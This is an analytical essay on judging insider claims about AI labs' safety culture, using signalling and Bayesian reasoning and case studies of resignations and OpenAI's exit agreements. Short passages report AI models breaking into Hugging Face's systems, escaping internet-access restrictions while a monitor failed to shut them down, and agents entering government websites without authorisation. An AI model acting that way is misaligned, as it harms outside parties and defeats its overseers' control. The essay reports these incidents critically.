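# How outsiders should weigh conflicting insider accounts of an AI lab's safety culture

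## What do insiders disagree about, and why can outsiders not simply check?

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and much of what the public knows about how carefully they do it comes from current and former employees, who often contradict one another. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had co-led the team responsible for preventing long-term disaster from advanced AI. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". That weekend OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied that they did not yet know when their more capable models would reach the company's safety bar for releases, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) includes both statements.

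The two statements do not strictly contradict each other. Leike was describing the past few years, while Altman and Brockman were describing what they would accept in future, so all three could have been telling the truth. But the statements read as opposite answers to whether OpenAI takes safety seriously, and no member of the public could go inside and check.

Leike's phrase "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in 1986, in its report on the review meeting that followed the Chernobyl accident. Five years later, in IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals that ensure safety issues get the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". Other definitions have followed. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from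 Britain's rail safety body, lists several, including "the way we do things around here", and says there is no universal one. For AI companies, it is more useful to define safety culture narrowly, as the shared habits and priorities that determine what an organisation does when safety conflicts with speed, cost or revenue.

Any company will do safety work that requires no sacrifice, so outsiders want to know what happens when safety conflicts with other goals, such as when a bad test result threatens a launch date. Companies don't let outsiders watch those decisions. A culture is also harder to check than a single incident, which has a date, participants and often a paper trail. It is a pattern across hundreds of decisions, including many where nothing went wrong and nobody wrote anything down.

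The IAEA's advisers called the attitudes behind safety "generally intangible" and proposed judging them by their visible signs. These include whether staff follow procedures even when a quicker method is available, whether they stop and think when something unforeseen happens, and what managers tell staff who are worried about a safety-related delay in restarting the plant. Someone assessing a power station can ask about these things at several levels of the organisation, but someone reading resignation posts on X can't.

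Outsiders can't judge a lab's safety culture from its written policies alone. The IAEA's advisers held that good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically, and predicted that everyone who read their description of a good culture would answer, "this is what we do already". Schein (2014), an organisational psychologist writing for an IAEA meeting, mentioned union members who often profess support for management's safety programme while keeping their own view of what is safe. An AI company could likewise publish a safety framework that its staff follow mechanically or privately disagree with.

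### Four kinds of claim

Insiders make claims about events, practices, motives and the future. These are worth separating because they differ a lot in who can know them and who can check them.

Claims about events are the easiest to settle. Microsoft, then OpenAI's biggest investor, tested GPT-4 in India without approval from the joint board that the two companies had set up to review models before release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on insider accounts collected by the reporter Keach Hagey, reports that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test. Microsoft at first denied to the *New York Times* that the tests had involved GPT-4. According to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, it confirmed that they had after an investigation by the *New Yorker*. A few people had known all along, but outsiders could not be sure until Microsoft confirmed it. It is harder to settle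 what the event reveals about OpenAI's culture. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the test, which would make Microsoft responsible for skipping the review. But the aftermath does reflect on OpenAI, and the researcher Jacob Hilton described the incident as "kind of completely ignored".

Claims about practices concern what usually happens. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI used to allow months for safety tests and now allowed days. The people who run the tests are the best witnesses to this, at least for their own team and period. Outsiders can check some of it against release dates and whatever test results the company publishes. But insiders may have seen different launches. Someone who saw two rushed launches out of ten can honestly report that launches get rushed, and a colleague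 who worked on the other eight can honestly deny it. Even insiders who agree on the number of days can disagree about whether testing got worse, since automated tests run faster than manual ones.

Insiders know less about motives than they tend to think. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI in February 2026 over the arrival of advertising in ChatGPT. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* quotes her *New York Times* article, in which she argued that the company was building an "economic engine" that "creates strong incentives to override its own rules". Anyone who understands how advertising makes money can assess an incentive. But even a person in the meeting mostly has to infer the stronger claim, that particular executives overrode a particular rule for the money, because she heard only the reasons people gave, and people don't always give their real ones. People can therefore agree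 completely about events and still dispute the motives. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026. Both sides accepted that the dismissals had happened but disagreed about why.

Insiders also disagree about forecasts. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a warning that reached more than 100 million people overnight. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) summarised the warning as saying that some of those developing AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. Insiders have some advantage in judging this forecast because they may have used models that the company has not released. But predicting what will happen by 2030 from what those models can do now depends on arguments that outsiders can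 also read and weigh, and nobody can check the prediction in advance.

An insider may expect a lab to compromise safety without having seen it do so. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he expected trouble later because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". On that point, his account is closer to evidence in favour of Anthropic's current practices, though anyone who read only the headlines would count it as evidence against them.

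Leike's thread can be divided in the same way. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research, which is a claim about practice. He was in an excellent position to know this, and the company's records of who asked for what could confirm or refute it. He was also concerned that OpenAI was not on course to solve the problems ahead, which is a forecast. The line about shiny products, which spread furthest, is a verdict on a whole company over several years and is the hardest part to check.

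### How two opposite accounts can both be true

People at the same company can work under quite different conditions. In the spring of 2024, while Leike's team was short of computing power, another OpenAI team was getting ready to test a new model, GPT-4o, for dangerous capabilities. A company representative said that this "preparedness" team had the full support of top executives. The Sun Journal reported that the team held dry runs in the weeks before launch and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also reported that if the results were alarming, the company would release an earlier version that the team had already tested.

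None of this contradicts Leike. His team researched how to control systems that did not exist yet, and no launch depended on that work. A company could easily pay for the tests a launch depends on while leaving longer-term research badly short of resources, and members of the two teams would then leave with opposite but accurate impressions.

The accounts of the GPT-4o tests overlap more than they first appear to. Futurism's *We basically failed at the process*, whose title is the critics' verdict, reported that OpenAI had compressed the testing. The company's representative agreed that the timing was tight. The two sides still disagree about whether the preparation made up for the lack of time, and two people who were there for the same week could well reach different conclusions on that.

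Insiders' judgments also depend on when they joined. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, described hundreds of people joining OpenAI after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, many of them from product, sales and marketing. Earlier staff had come from AI research or safety to what was then a noncommercial lab. An employee who remembers that lab will probably see decline, while one who came from an ordinary software company may see more safety work than she ever has before. Goldman also noted that many dozens of employees were still working on safety, and that it was an open question whether they shared their departed colleagues' concerns.

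The same care applies to Coxon, who introduced himself as having spent three years at the two companies. Only about four months of that was at Anthropic, so his experience is mostly evidence about OpenAI. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text, and not on the safety teams.

Sometimes, though, the speakers agree on nearly all the facts. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, answered Coxon's posts the next day. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Hubinger said that Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligent systems and was not clearly on track to get one. He also said he believed Anthropic "is trying its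 best", and he stayed at the company. *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the blogger paddo, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, telling CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

They disagree about how much risk is acceptable and what to do about it. Coxon thought the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei proposed setting a pace for development without halting it. Their disagreement involves an argument that people at the labs have made for years, that if a careful company stops, a less careful one takes the lead. Hubinger considers that reason enough to keep working, but Coxon does not. An outsider could read every document Anthropic has and still not learn which of them is right, because the answer depends partly on moral judgment and partly on a guess about what competitors would do.

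### What staff own, and what they may say

AI companies pay their staff a salary plus equity, meaning shares or share-like units in the company. The equity vests, meaning employees earn it in portions by staying. At Anthropic, according to Coxon, nothing vests in the first six months. Employees own their vested equity, but it is harder to sell while the company is private. They usually sell through a tender offer, an organised sale in which holders may sell some of their shares to investors or back to the company. A stock exchange listing opens a much larger market, and in September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for one.

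Equity can be worth far more than a salary. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in 2024 that many people at OpenAI received more of their pay in equity units than in cash, and that they could sell those units only at tender offers hosted by the company. Former employees who still hold equity therefore have much the same stake as current employees. Both get richer when the company's valuation rises, and both have a reason to stay on good terms with the company if they need its permission to sell.

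Contracts restrict what either group may say, and people often confuse two types. A nondisclosure agreement forbids revealing confidential information, such as the test results of an unreleased model, even to praise the model. A nondisparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even when the criticism is opinion or rests on public facts, so a former employee who tells a friend that the company's latest published paper is poor may have broken one.

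Most technology companies use nondisclosure agreements, which is why many resignation posts are vague. The writer can say she has lost confidence in the leadership but can't publish the memo that caused it. A vague post is therefore weak evidence that no such memo exists. Nondisparagement agreements, which OpenAI's exit papers contained until 2024, can also stop her from saying she has lost confidence.

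### How far one statement should move an outsider

Someone who can't check a statement still has to decide how much weight to give it. The standard tool is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose an outsider starts out thinking that there is a 30% chance that a lab's safety culture is poor. This starting figure is the prior. Then a senior researcher resigns and publishes a harsh statement, and the outsider judges that such a statement is three times as probable at a lab with a poor culture as at one with a good culture. Imagine 100 labs, 30 of them poor. If 60% of the poor labs produce a statement like this, that makes 18. If 20% of the 70 good labs do, that makes 14. Of the 32 labs with a harsh statement, 18 are poor, or about 56%. The general rule is easiest to write in odds:

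odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Here the starting odds are 30 to 70. Multiplying by three gives 90 to 70, which is again about 56%. This procedure is called Bayesian updating, and it can also lower an estimate. If a colleague's defence of the lab is half as probable when the culture is poor as when it is good, the same 30% falls to about 18%. These numbers and all the priors and likelihood ratios that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for any AI company.

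The ratio has little to do with how alarming or sincere a statement sounds. Careful and careless companies both announce that they take safety very seriously, as the IAEA's advisers foresaw, so such an announcement has a ratio close to one and should barely change an outsider's estimate. Leike's statement deserves more weight, but that weight is limited because heads of research at well-run companies also fall out with their bosses over resources. The prior matters as much as the ratio. A reader who began at 10% and accepted the same factor of three would end at 25%, so two people can agree on how strong the evidence in a resignation thread is and still disagree about whether the lab is probably a bad one.

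## What does it show when someone gives up money or a job to speak?

It costs a company nothing to say that it takes safety seriously, whether or not that is true. Economists call such a statement cheap talk. Cheap talk can still be informative. People sensibly follow a friend's restaurant recommendation, for example, because the friend wants them to eat well. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a costless statement can convey when the speaker and the listener want different things.

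In their model, a speaker knows a fact and a listener has to act on it. Suppose the fact is a lab's level of safety, on a scale from 0 to 100, and every level is equally likely beforehand. The public wants to estimate the level correctly, but a spokesperson wants the estimate to be 5 points too high. She can't convey an exact number, because if people believed her figures, she would add 5. Once they knew that, they would subtract 5, so she would have to add 10, and so on. She can still convey rough categories. The most informative stable arrangement has three messages, which amount to "below 13", "13 to 47" and "above 47". A spokesperson for a lab at 20 won't use the top message, because people would then estimate about 73, and she wants them to estimate 25.

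If she wants the public's estimate to be 10 points too high, she can credibly send only two messages, one for scores below 30 and one for scores above it. If she wants it to be 25 or more points too high, she can't credibly send any, and the public does best to ignore her. The messages also cover wider ranges towards the top of the scale. Even with a bias of 5 points, her most favourable message covers more than half the scale, while her least favourable covers about an eighth. The public therefore gets more precise information when she admits that things are bad than when she says they are good.

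Nobody has measured how biased any AI company's spokespeople are. But a company that is about to sell shares to the public presumably wants people to think much better of it than a neutral observer would, so its general assurances probably carry almost no information. Lying is much riskier for the company in a share prospectus, where it is illegal, than in an email to a reporter.

### What each speaker stands to gain and lose

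A spokesperson's interests are easy to identify because everyone knows who pays them. Other insiders' interests are harder to identify, and the same person often has interests that conflict.

| Speaker | If she praises the lab | If she criticises the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Spokesperson | Does what the company pays her for | Loses her job |
| Stayer with unvested equity | Pleases her managers and supports the price of shares she has yet to earn | Risks dismissal, and with it all the unvested shares |
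| Leaver now at a rival lab | Helps her new employer's competitor and makes her own move look odd | Pleases her new employer and justifies the move |
| Leaver now at an advocacy group | Weakens the case on which the group raises money | Gains attention and standing in her new job |
| Leaver with no new employer | Keeps her references and the chance of going back | May frighten off other employers, or may attract offers and fame |

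Vested equity complicates the last three rows because people who leave a company may still hold equity in it. Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks after he posted his thread about OpenAI. The thread suited his next employer, but it could have cost him money on any OpenAI equity he still owned. An outsider who considers only one of these effects will misjudge his incentives.

A statement that goes against the speaker's interest deserves more weight, because fewer people would make it if it were false. For this reason, American federal courts, which generally refuse to hear second-hand statements, make an exception when the original speaker can't testify and the statement was so damaging to her interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if she believed it.

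Suppose 10% of stayers at labs with a poor safety culture criticise their employer in public, and 2% of stayers at good labs do. One stayer's criticism then multiplies the odds of a poor culture by five. The other 90% and 98% praise the lab or keep quiet, so hearing no criticism from a particular stayer lowers the odds by only about 8% (0.90 / 0.98 ≈ 0.92). Stayers have an incentive to speak well of their employer, which makes their criticism strong evidence and their praise very weak evidence.

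By this standard, the most useful statements in the Anthropic dispute are those that didn't help the speaker's own side. Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, said the company had no plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Coxon, a critic, said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

It isn't always obvious, though, whether an insider's warning helps or hurts the company's interests. A warning that its models could kill everyone sounds bad for the company, but investors can also take it as evidence that the models are extremely powerful, so some people see such warnings as advertising. That explanation is less plausible for specific complaints. A dangerous model may impress an investor, but a monitoring system that fails to shut the model down probably wouldn't.

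### When a sacrifice separates the sincere from the rest

Since words convey so little on their own, outsiders look at what speakers have given up. Michael Spence set out the logic in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which is about why employers pay more for people with degrees. In his main example, able workers are worth 2 to an employer and less able workers are worth 1. Employers can't tell them apart, but they can see how much education each worker has. A less able worker gives up 1 in effort and money for each unit of education, while an able worker gives up half as much.

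Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a required amount of education and 1 to everyone else, and each unit of education costs able workers 0.5 and other workers 1. If the requirement is below 1 unit, everybody studies, and employers learn nothing from the degree. If it is above 2 units, nobody studies. Between 1 and 2 units, studying is worthwhile only for able workers, so employers can identify them by their degrees even if the course taught them nothing useful.

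In Spence's example, both groups gain the same amount but face different costs. With a resignation, the cost is usually the same and the gains differ. Equity has the same market value whoever gives it up, but sincere and insincere speakers gain different things by speaking. Each will give it up if the gain exceeds the cost, so giving it up distinguishes them only if the cost lies between the two gains.

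Suppose a researcher believes her lab is endangering people and would pay up to $2 million to say so publicly. A colleague doesn't believe it, but would enjoy the attention and expects to earn $300,000 from speeches and a book. If speaking out costs $100,000, both will do it, and the public can't tell from this which of them is sincere. If it costs $1 million, only the sincere researcher will speak. If it costs $3 million, neither will, and the public won't hear her concerns.

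The cost must also come from speaking, not just from leaving. Anyone who quits a company before their equity vests loses that equity, even if they leave quietly to join a start-up. Mills reported that Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic. That loss is evidence that he really wanted to leave, but it is much weaker evidence for what he said afterwards, because he would have lost the equity even if he had said nothing.

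### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in April 2024 meets Spence's condition unusually well. Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. Departing employees who would not sign the nondisparagement agreement in OpenAI's exit papers stood to lose their vested equity, and Kokotajlo refused to sign. He estimated that the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth, and the *New York Times* put its value at roughly $1.7 million.

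He bore this cost in order to speak, since he had already left and earned the equity, and could have kept it by signing and staying silent. It is difficult to think of an insincere motive that would have been worth that much to him. He was little known outside his field and had no reason to expect that criticising OpenAI would earn him $1.7 million.

In the end Kokotajlo kept all his units. The exit terms became public in May 2024, and within days OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. He was free to criticise the company, though he remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

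His refusal is evidence of what he believed and wanted at the time, because he expected to lose the money when he refused. The fact that he didn't lose it in the end doesn't weaken that evidence.

It matters how likely he thought he was to lose the equity. If he had been sure that OpenAI would back down, he would have risked little by refusing. But there is not much sign that he was. The company had put the threat in writing, and it reversed course only after a public outcry that few people would have predicted in April. Even if he thought the chance of losing the equity was only 50%, he was taking a large risk, because it made up most of what his family owned.

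After OpenAI's promise, an employee who leaves and refuses similar terms has good reason to expect that she will keep her vested equity, so her refusal is weaker evidence than his was. Outsiders should check what the rules were when each person decided.

### How large a loss is, and to whom

A hypothetical executive worth $30 million who gave up $3 million to speak would lose more money than Kokotajlo stood to lose, and newspapers would probably lead with her figure. But she would still have $27 million, while his family would have been left with about $300,000.

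Economists often handle this with logarithmic utility, the assumption that each doubling of a person's wealth adds the same amount to her wellbeing, and each halving takes the same amount away. The loss then depends only on the share of her wealth that she gives up:

loss of wellbeing = −ln(1 − share of wealth given up)

For an 85% loss this is −ln(0.15), or about 1.90. For a 10% loss it is −ln(0.90), or about 0.105, so his expected loss weighs about 18 times as much as hers. On this scale, losing 85% equals nearly three halvings of one's wealth, and losing 10% equals about a seventh of one halving.

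If Kokotajlo thought the chance of losing the equity was only 50%, his expected loss still weighed nine times as much as her certain loss. At a 10% chance, it weighed slightly less than twice as much.

The figure of 18 depends heavily on what counts as wealth. A skilled AI researcher in his early thirties can expect to earn a lot, and those future earnings are a kind of wealth too. If both people can expect future earnings worth $3 million today, Kokotajlo was risking $1.7 million out of $5 million, and the executive would be giving up $3 million out of $33 million. His loss would then weigh about four times as much as hers, so the ranking stays the same, but 18 shouldn't be quoted as a measurement.

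The calculation also doesn't make his testimony 18 times as credible, because it compares only what each person gave up to speak. Once that sacrifice is well above anything an insincere speaker could hope to gain, a larger one hardly changes the probability that the speaker is sincere. The executive's case is less clear, because someone with $27 million left might well think a reputation for courage is worth $3 million.

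### Sincere people can be wrong

In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transit worker in New York, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements warning that Judgment Day would arrive on 21 May. He was clearly sincere, but the prediction was wrong.

An insider at an AI lab has far better evidence than Fitzpatrick had, but she has it because of her access, and her sacrifice adds nothing to it. Giving up money or a job removes the doubt that she believes what she is saying. She may still have seen only one team, generalised from two bad launches, or misread her managers' motives.

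This limits how much any sacrifice can tell an outsider. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a sincere senior researcher would publish a harsh statement at 60% of labs with a poor safety culture and 20% of those with a good one, a ratio of three. An insincere one publishes whenever it suits her, which is 40% of the time at both kinds of lab, a ratio of one. If an outsider thinks the speaker is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, the chance of seeing the statement is 50% at a poor lab and 30% at a good one. That ratio is about 1.7, which would raise an outsider's estimate that the lab has a poor safety culture from 30% to about 42%.

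If the speaker gives up a fortune, removing all doubt about her sincerity, the ratio rises to three and the estimate to 56%. Giving up more can't raise either number, because the ratio of three reflects how well sincere researchers in this example can tell a poor lab from a good one. To raise the estimate further, an outsider needs to know what she saw.

A careful person who stakes 85% of her family's wealth on a belief has probably checked her reasons more thoroughly than someone who writes an angry post, so a large sacrifice can also be some evidence that the speaker has strong grounds. How much depends on whether she is careful, and her record of past judgments is a better guide to that than the amount she gave up. But a sacrifice can make her later statements less reliable. Someone who has given up a great deal for a belief has a strong motive not to discover that it was mistaken, so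 what she believed when she made the choice may be better evidence than what she says about the company two years later.

Outsiders should weigh what a speaker gave up against what they expected to gain. Some people who leave become famous. National radio interviewed David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, one week after his resignation essay appeared (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). Research institutes and advocacy groups hire former insiders, partly because their criticism is influential. People whose friends worry about AI can also earn a good deal of respect from them by leaving a lab on principle, even if nobody else notices.

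Kokotajlo became much better known. In 2025 he and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of rapid AI progress. But if we judge his sacrifice by what he expected to lose, we should also consider what he expected to gain, and in April 2024 he could hardly have counted on that success. People who resign now have seen earlier resignations draw huge audiences, so they can expect more attention than he could, and giving up the same amount of money is weaker evidence of their sincerity.

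### Robinson's essay and the argument about leavers' money

Robinson's essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", appeared in the *Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026), he had spent three and a half years at the company and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. He had also helped to draft its preparedness framework, which sets out how it handles its models' most dangerous capabilities. He wrote that OpenAI was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" as it hurried from one launch to the next.

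He objected above all to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards in response. He thought this had served the company well in the past, but that more capable systems needed the methods of nuclear power and aviation, where several layers of backup keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, also quoted him describing his former colleagues as people who "work hard, and try to make good choices". This small concession suggests that he was not simply trying to do as much damage as possible.

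OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. None of this contradicts Robinson's complaint that OpenAI finds problems too late, because a company can pause every time it finds a problem and still find it too late.

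Much of the public argument was about his money instead. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, collected the reactions. One commenter wanted a rule that anyone who announces they are leaving an AI company on grounds of conscience must disclose how many shares they own and how much they have cashed out. Another suggested that people find their moral compass once their descendants no longer need to work. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, most of the prominent comments questioned the writer, and one complained that such letters now arrive every two weeks. A few suspected the essay was covert marketing for OpenAI's stock market listing.

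Neither Reuters nor 爱范儿 reports how much OpenAI equity Robinson held, how much he had sold or whether he has disclosed any of it. Without those figures, readers cannot calculate what resigning cost him, though they can do so roughly for Kokotajlo. He gave up his salary and any unvested equity, as everyone who leaves does. If OpenAI has kept its 2024 promise, publishing the essay did not put his vested equity at risk of cancellation.

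The critics have a point about share sales. OpenAI has held several tender offers, including one in October 2025 in which current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares. An employee worth $10 million might hold $9 million of it in equity. If she gives up all the equity to speak, her loss under the formula above is 2.30. If she first sells $6 million of it and gives up the remaining $3 million, her loss is 0.36, less than a sixth as much. In both cases, it would be accurate to report that she surrendered all her shares. Some disclosure would therefore be useful, and what she sold in the last year or two matters as much as what she held on her last day.

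But the critics draw the wrong conclusion from wealth. It makes a resignation a weaker signal of sincerity, because the resignation hurts less, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to lie. A wealthy leaver depends less on a new employer, speaking fees or her old managers' goodwill, so in those respects she is freer to tell the truth. One of Robinson's defenders made roughly this argument, saying that people in America without money don't dare to speak, and that a statement isn't false because someone needed money to make it.

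Disclosure might also embarrass the people asking for it. If Robinson still held a great deal of OpenAI equity, his essay would become more credible, since he would be risking his own money by criticising the company shortly before a listing. Readers ought to worry instead about a stake in a rival, which would gain if customers and recruits left OpenAI. A sensible disclosure rule would include stakes in rivals and would also apply to anyone who publicly defends a lab. Employees who reply to a resignation essay with reassurance often have more unvested equity than the person who wrote it, and few people ask them how much they hold.

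Several of Robinson's points do not depend on his sincerity. 爱范儿 relays his account of two failures in 2026. In one, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone at OpenAI knowing. In the other, after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, a model in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The monitoring system was meant to shut the model down automatically but only alerted staff. OpenAI reported the second failure itself, so that part of his case would be just as strong if he had given up nothing to speak.

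Robinson also wrote that in three and a half years he never met a colleague with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control. OpenAI could refute the suggestion that it lacks such people by naming a few, but the replies that Reuters and Constantin relayed do not address it. Whether OpenAI needs them is a matter of judgment, and Robinson's position gives his judgment some weight. He oversaw 12 sets of safety reports, so he had seen many launches, and in calling the process inadequate he was criticising work he had partly done himself.

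### When a company pays

Companies can make sacrifices too, and the same test applies to them. Constantin reported that OpenAI shelved the launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in the week before Robinson's essay, after it failed the company's own safety tests. According to iHeart's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, explained that the model did not meet the company's standards. The decision followed incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions, including by getting into US government websites without authorisation.

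Holding back a finished model costs a company revenue and gives its competitors time to catch up, so doing it is better evidence of the company's priorities than any statement about them. Such decisions define a safety culture, and in this case the company chose safety, which fits the spokesperson's claim that OpenAI holds models back when it needs to.

To apply Spence's condition, an outsider has to judge whether a careless company would have done the same. It might well have. The fault was a commercial defect as well as a danger, because customers don't want to pay for an agent that ignores the limits they set. Releasing the model could also have brought lawsuits, attention from regulators and a scandal just before the listing. Suppose a careful company would shelve a model like this 90% of the time and a careless one, for purely selfish reasons, 50% of the time. An outsider who had put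 the chance of a poor culture at 30% should then lower it to about 19%. That is a real change, but it would be much larger if only safety researchers could have detected the fault.

OpenAI's loss was also limited. By November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in one of his weekly round-ups. Outsiders also tend to hear about launches that a company stops, but rarely about those that managers go ahead with despite a worrying result, so one shelved model is weak evidence of how often OpenAI makes the harder choice.

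Anthropic's example is harder to judge. Mills (2026), in *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm*, quoted a spokesperson saying that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The spokesperson cited delays in pre-training a recent model, which had allowed time for more security. A delay at that stage can leave expensive computers idle and push back all later work.

However, better security also protects Anthropic's property. A finished model is very expensive to make, so even a company that cared only about profit would accept some delay to keep thieves from copying it. An outsider can't tell how much of the delay was for the public's benefit without knowing which threats the extra security was meant to stop.

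The public knows about this delay mainly because a spokesperson mentioned it. Employers in Spence's model could look at a diploma, but nobody outside Anthropic can see how long the delay lasted, what it cost or whether the computers were busy with another project. Until Anthropic publishes such details, the spokesperson's statement is cheap talk about a costly act, and it deserves only a little more weight than other cheap talk. Kokotajlo's 85% was his own estimate too, but the threat to his equity was in OpenAI's paperwork, which other people could read.

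Mills also reported that OpenAI had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and that researchers and employees feared executives would choose profits over safety. A company gives up nothing on the day it adopts such a requirement. Outsiders will be able to judge the requirements better when a model fails one shortly before a launch that OpenAI badly wants, provided that someone tells them about the failure.

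## What does silence mean when criticism is penalised?

Most people who leave an AI company say nothing in public about how it handles safety, but their silence doesn't necessarily mean they were satisfied. Before May 2024, hardly any of the hundreds of people who had left OpenAI criticised it publicly. Most of them had probably signed a contract that banned them from criticising the company or telling anyone about the contract, so an outsider could have mistaken their silence for evidence that OpenAI was careful.

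### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI had been giving departing staff these agreements since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong that quotes the main clauses. Signers promised never to disparage the company to anyone and to keep the terms secret "now and forever". Anyone who broke these promises was liable without limit for any damage to OpenAI, so a single blog post could in principle have cost its writer more than they owned.

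From 2019, not signing was also costly because OpenAI had started paying staff partly in equity. Leavers who held vested units had 60 days to sign or lose them. Two leaked sets of exit papers expired after only seven days, and when one leaver asked for an extra week to review them, a company representative insisted on the original deadline.

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on 17 May 2024, the week Leike resigned. She reported that departing employees broke the agreement if they even acknowledged that it existed. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced that passage on his blog. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, so he was one of the few people who could talk about the agreement.

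Altman apologised the next day in a statement that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reprints. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He also said the provision should not have been in any company document, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

Piper's second report, on 22 May, made this harder to believe. She had obtained hundreds of pages of company documents, including the incorporation papers of the company that handles staff equity. Altman had signed those papers in April 2023, and they gave OpenAI several ways to cancel a former employee's units or stop her from selling them. Other senior executives had signed the exit papers. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman had known.

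Altman's signature proves that he was responsible for the terms and could easily have known about them. It doesn't quite prove that he did know, because chief executives sign a lot of papers drafted by lawyers and some don't read every page. But a California employment lawyer told Piper that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual", so a law firm probably hadn't copied the clause in out of habit, and somebody at OpenAI must have wanted it.

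Todor Markov, a former employee, later accused Altman of lying about it. In April 2025 he and eleven other former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and Markov added a declaration of his own. Fortune (2025) quotes him calling Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied directly to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices. People who make false declarations to a court risk prosecution, so his accusation deserves more weight than a post on X. But Markov was working at Anthropic by then, and even an honest witness can only infer what another person knew. The terms themselves can be checked directly, because the documents are now public.

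### Who was released, and what OpenAI could still do

OpenAI responded to the second report by dropping nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also said it would release former staff from their promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the leaver, and usually only senior people can negotiate one. Piper believed the exceptions included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and probably the people who had left to found Anthropic. If she was right, the leaders of OpenAI's closest rival may have a contractual reason not to criticise it.

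In some of the release emails, OpenAI released the recipient from the nondisparagement clause, while in others it said only that it did not intend to enforce the agreement. One person who had left in the nonprofit days was released but noticed that he still couldn't say so, because he had also promised not to reveal that the agreement existed. He wrote to the company and got permission before mentioning it in public. He admitted that he might have been unusually cautious.

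When one departing employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped talking about cancelling his units and instead told him he would be excluded from future tender offers. Former employees had no other practical way to sell, so this was nearly as bad as cancellation. OpenAI could have excluded every critic in this way without breaking its promise never to cancel vested units.

After OpenAI released Jacob Hilton from the agreement he had signed when he left about a year earlier, he asked the company for a legally enforceable guarantee that former staff would have equal access to share sales. He said the public should not expect them to be candid until OpenAI gave one. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had changed its policy so that current and former employees could take part on equal terms. That removed much of the threat, though OpenAI could change the policy back. A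 stock market listing would remove most of the remaining threat, because shareholders could then sell without OpenAI's help.

### Anthropic's agreements, and the terms in 2026

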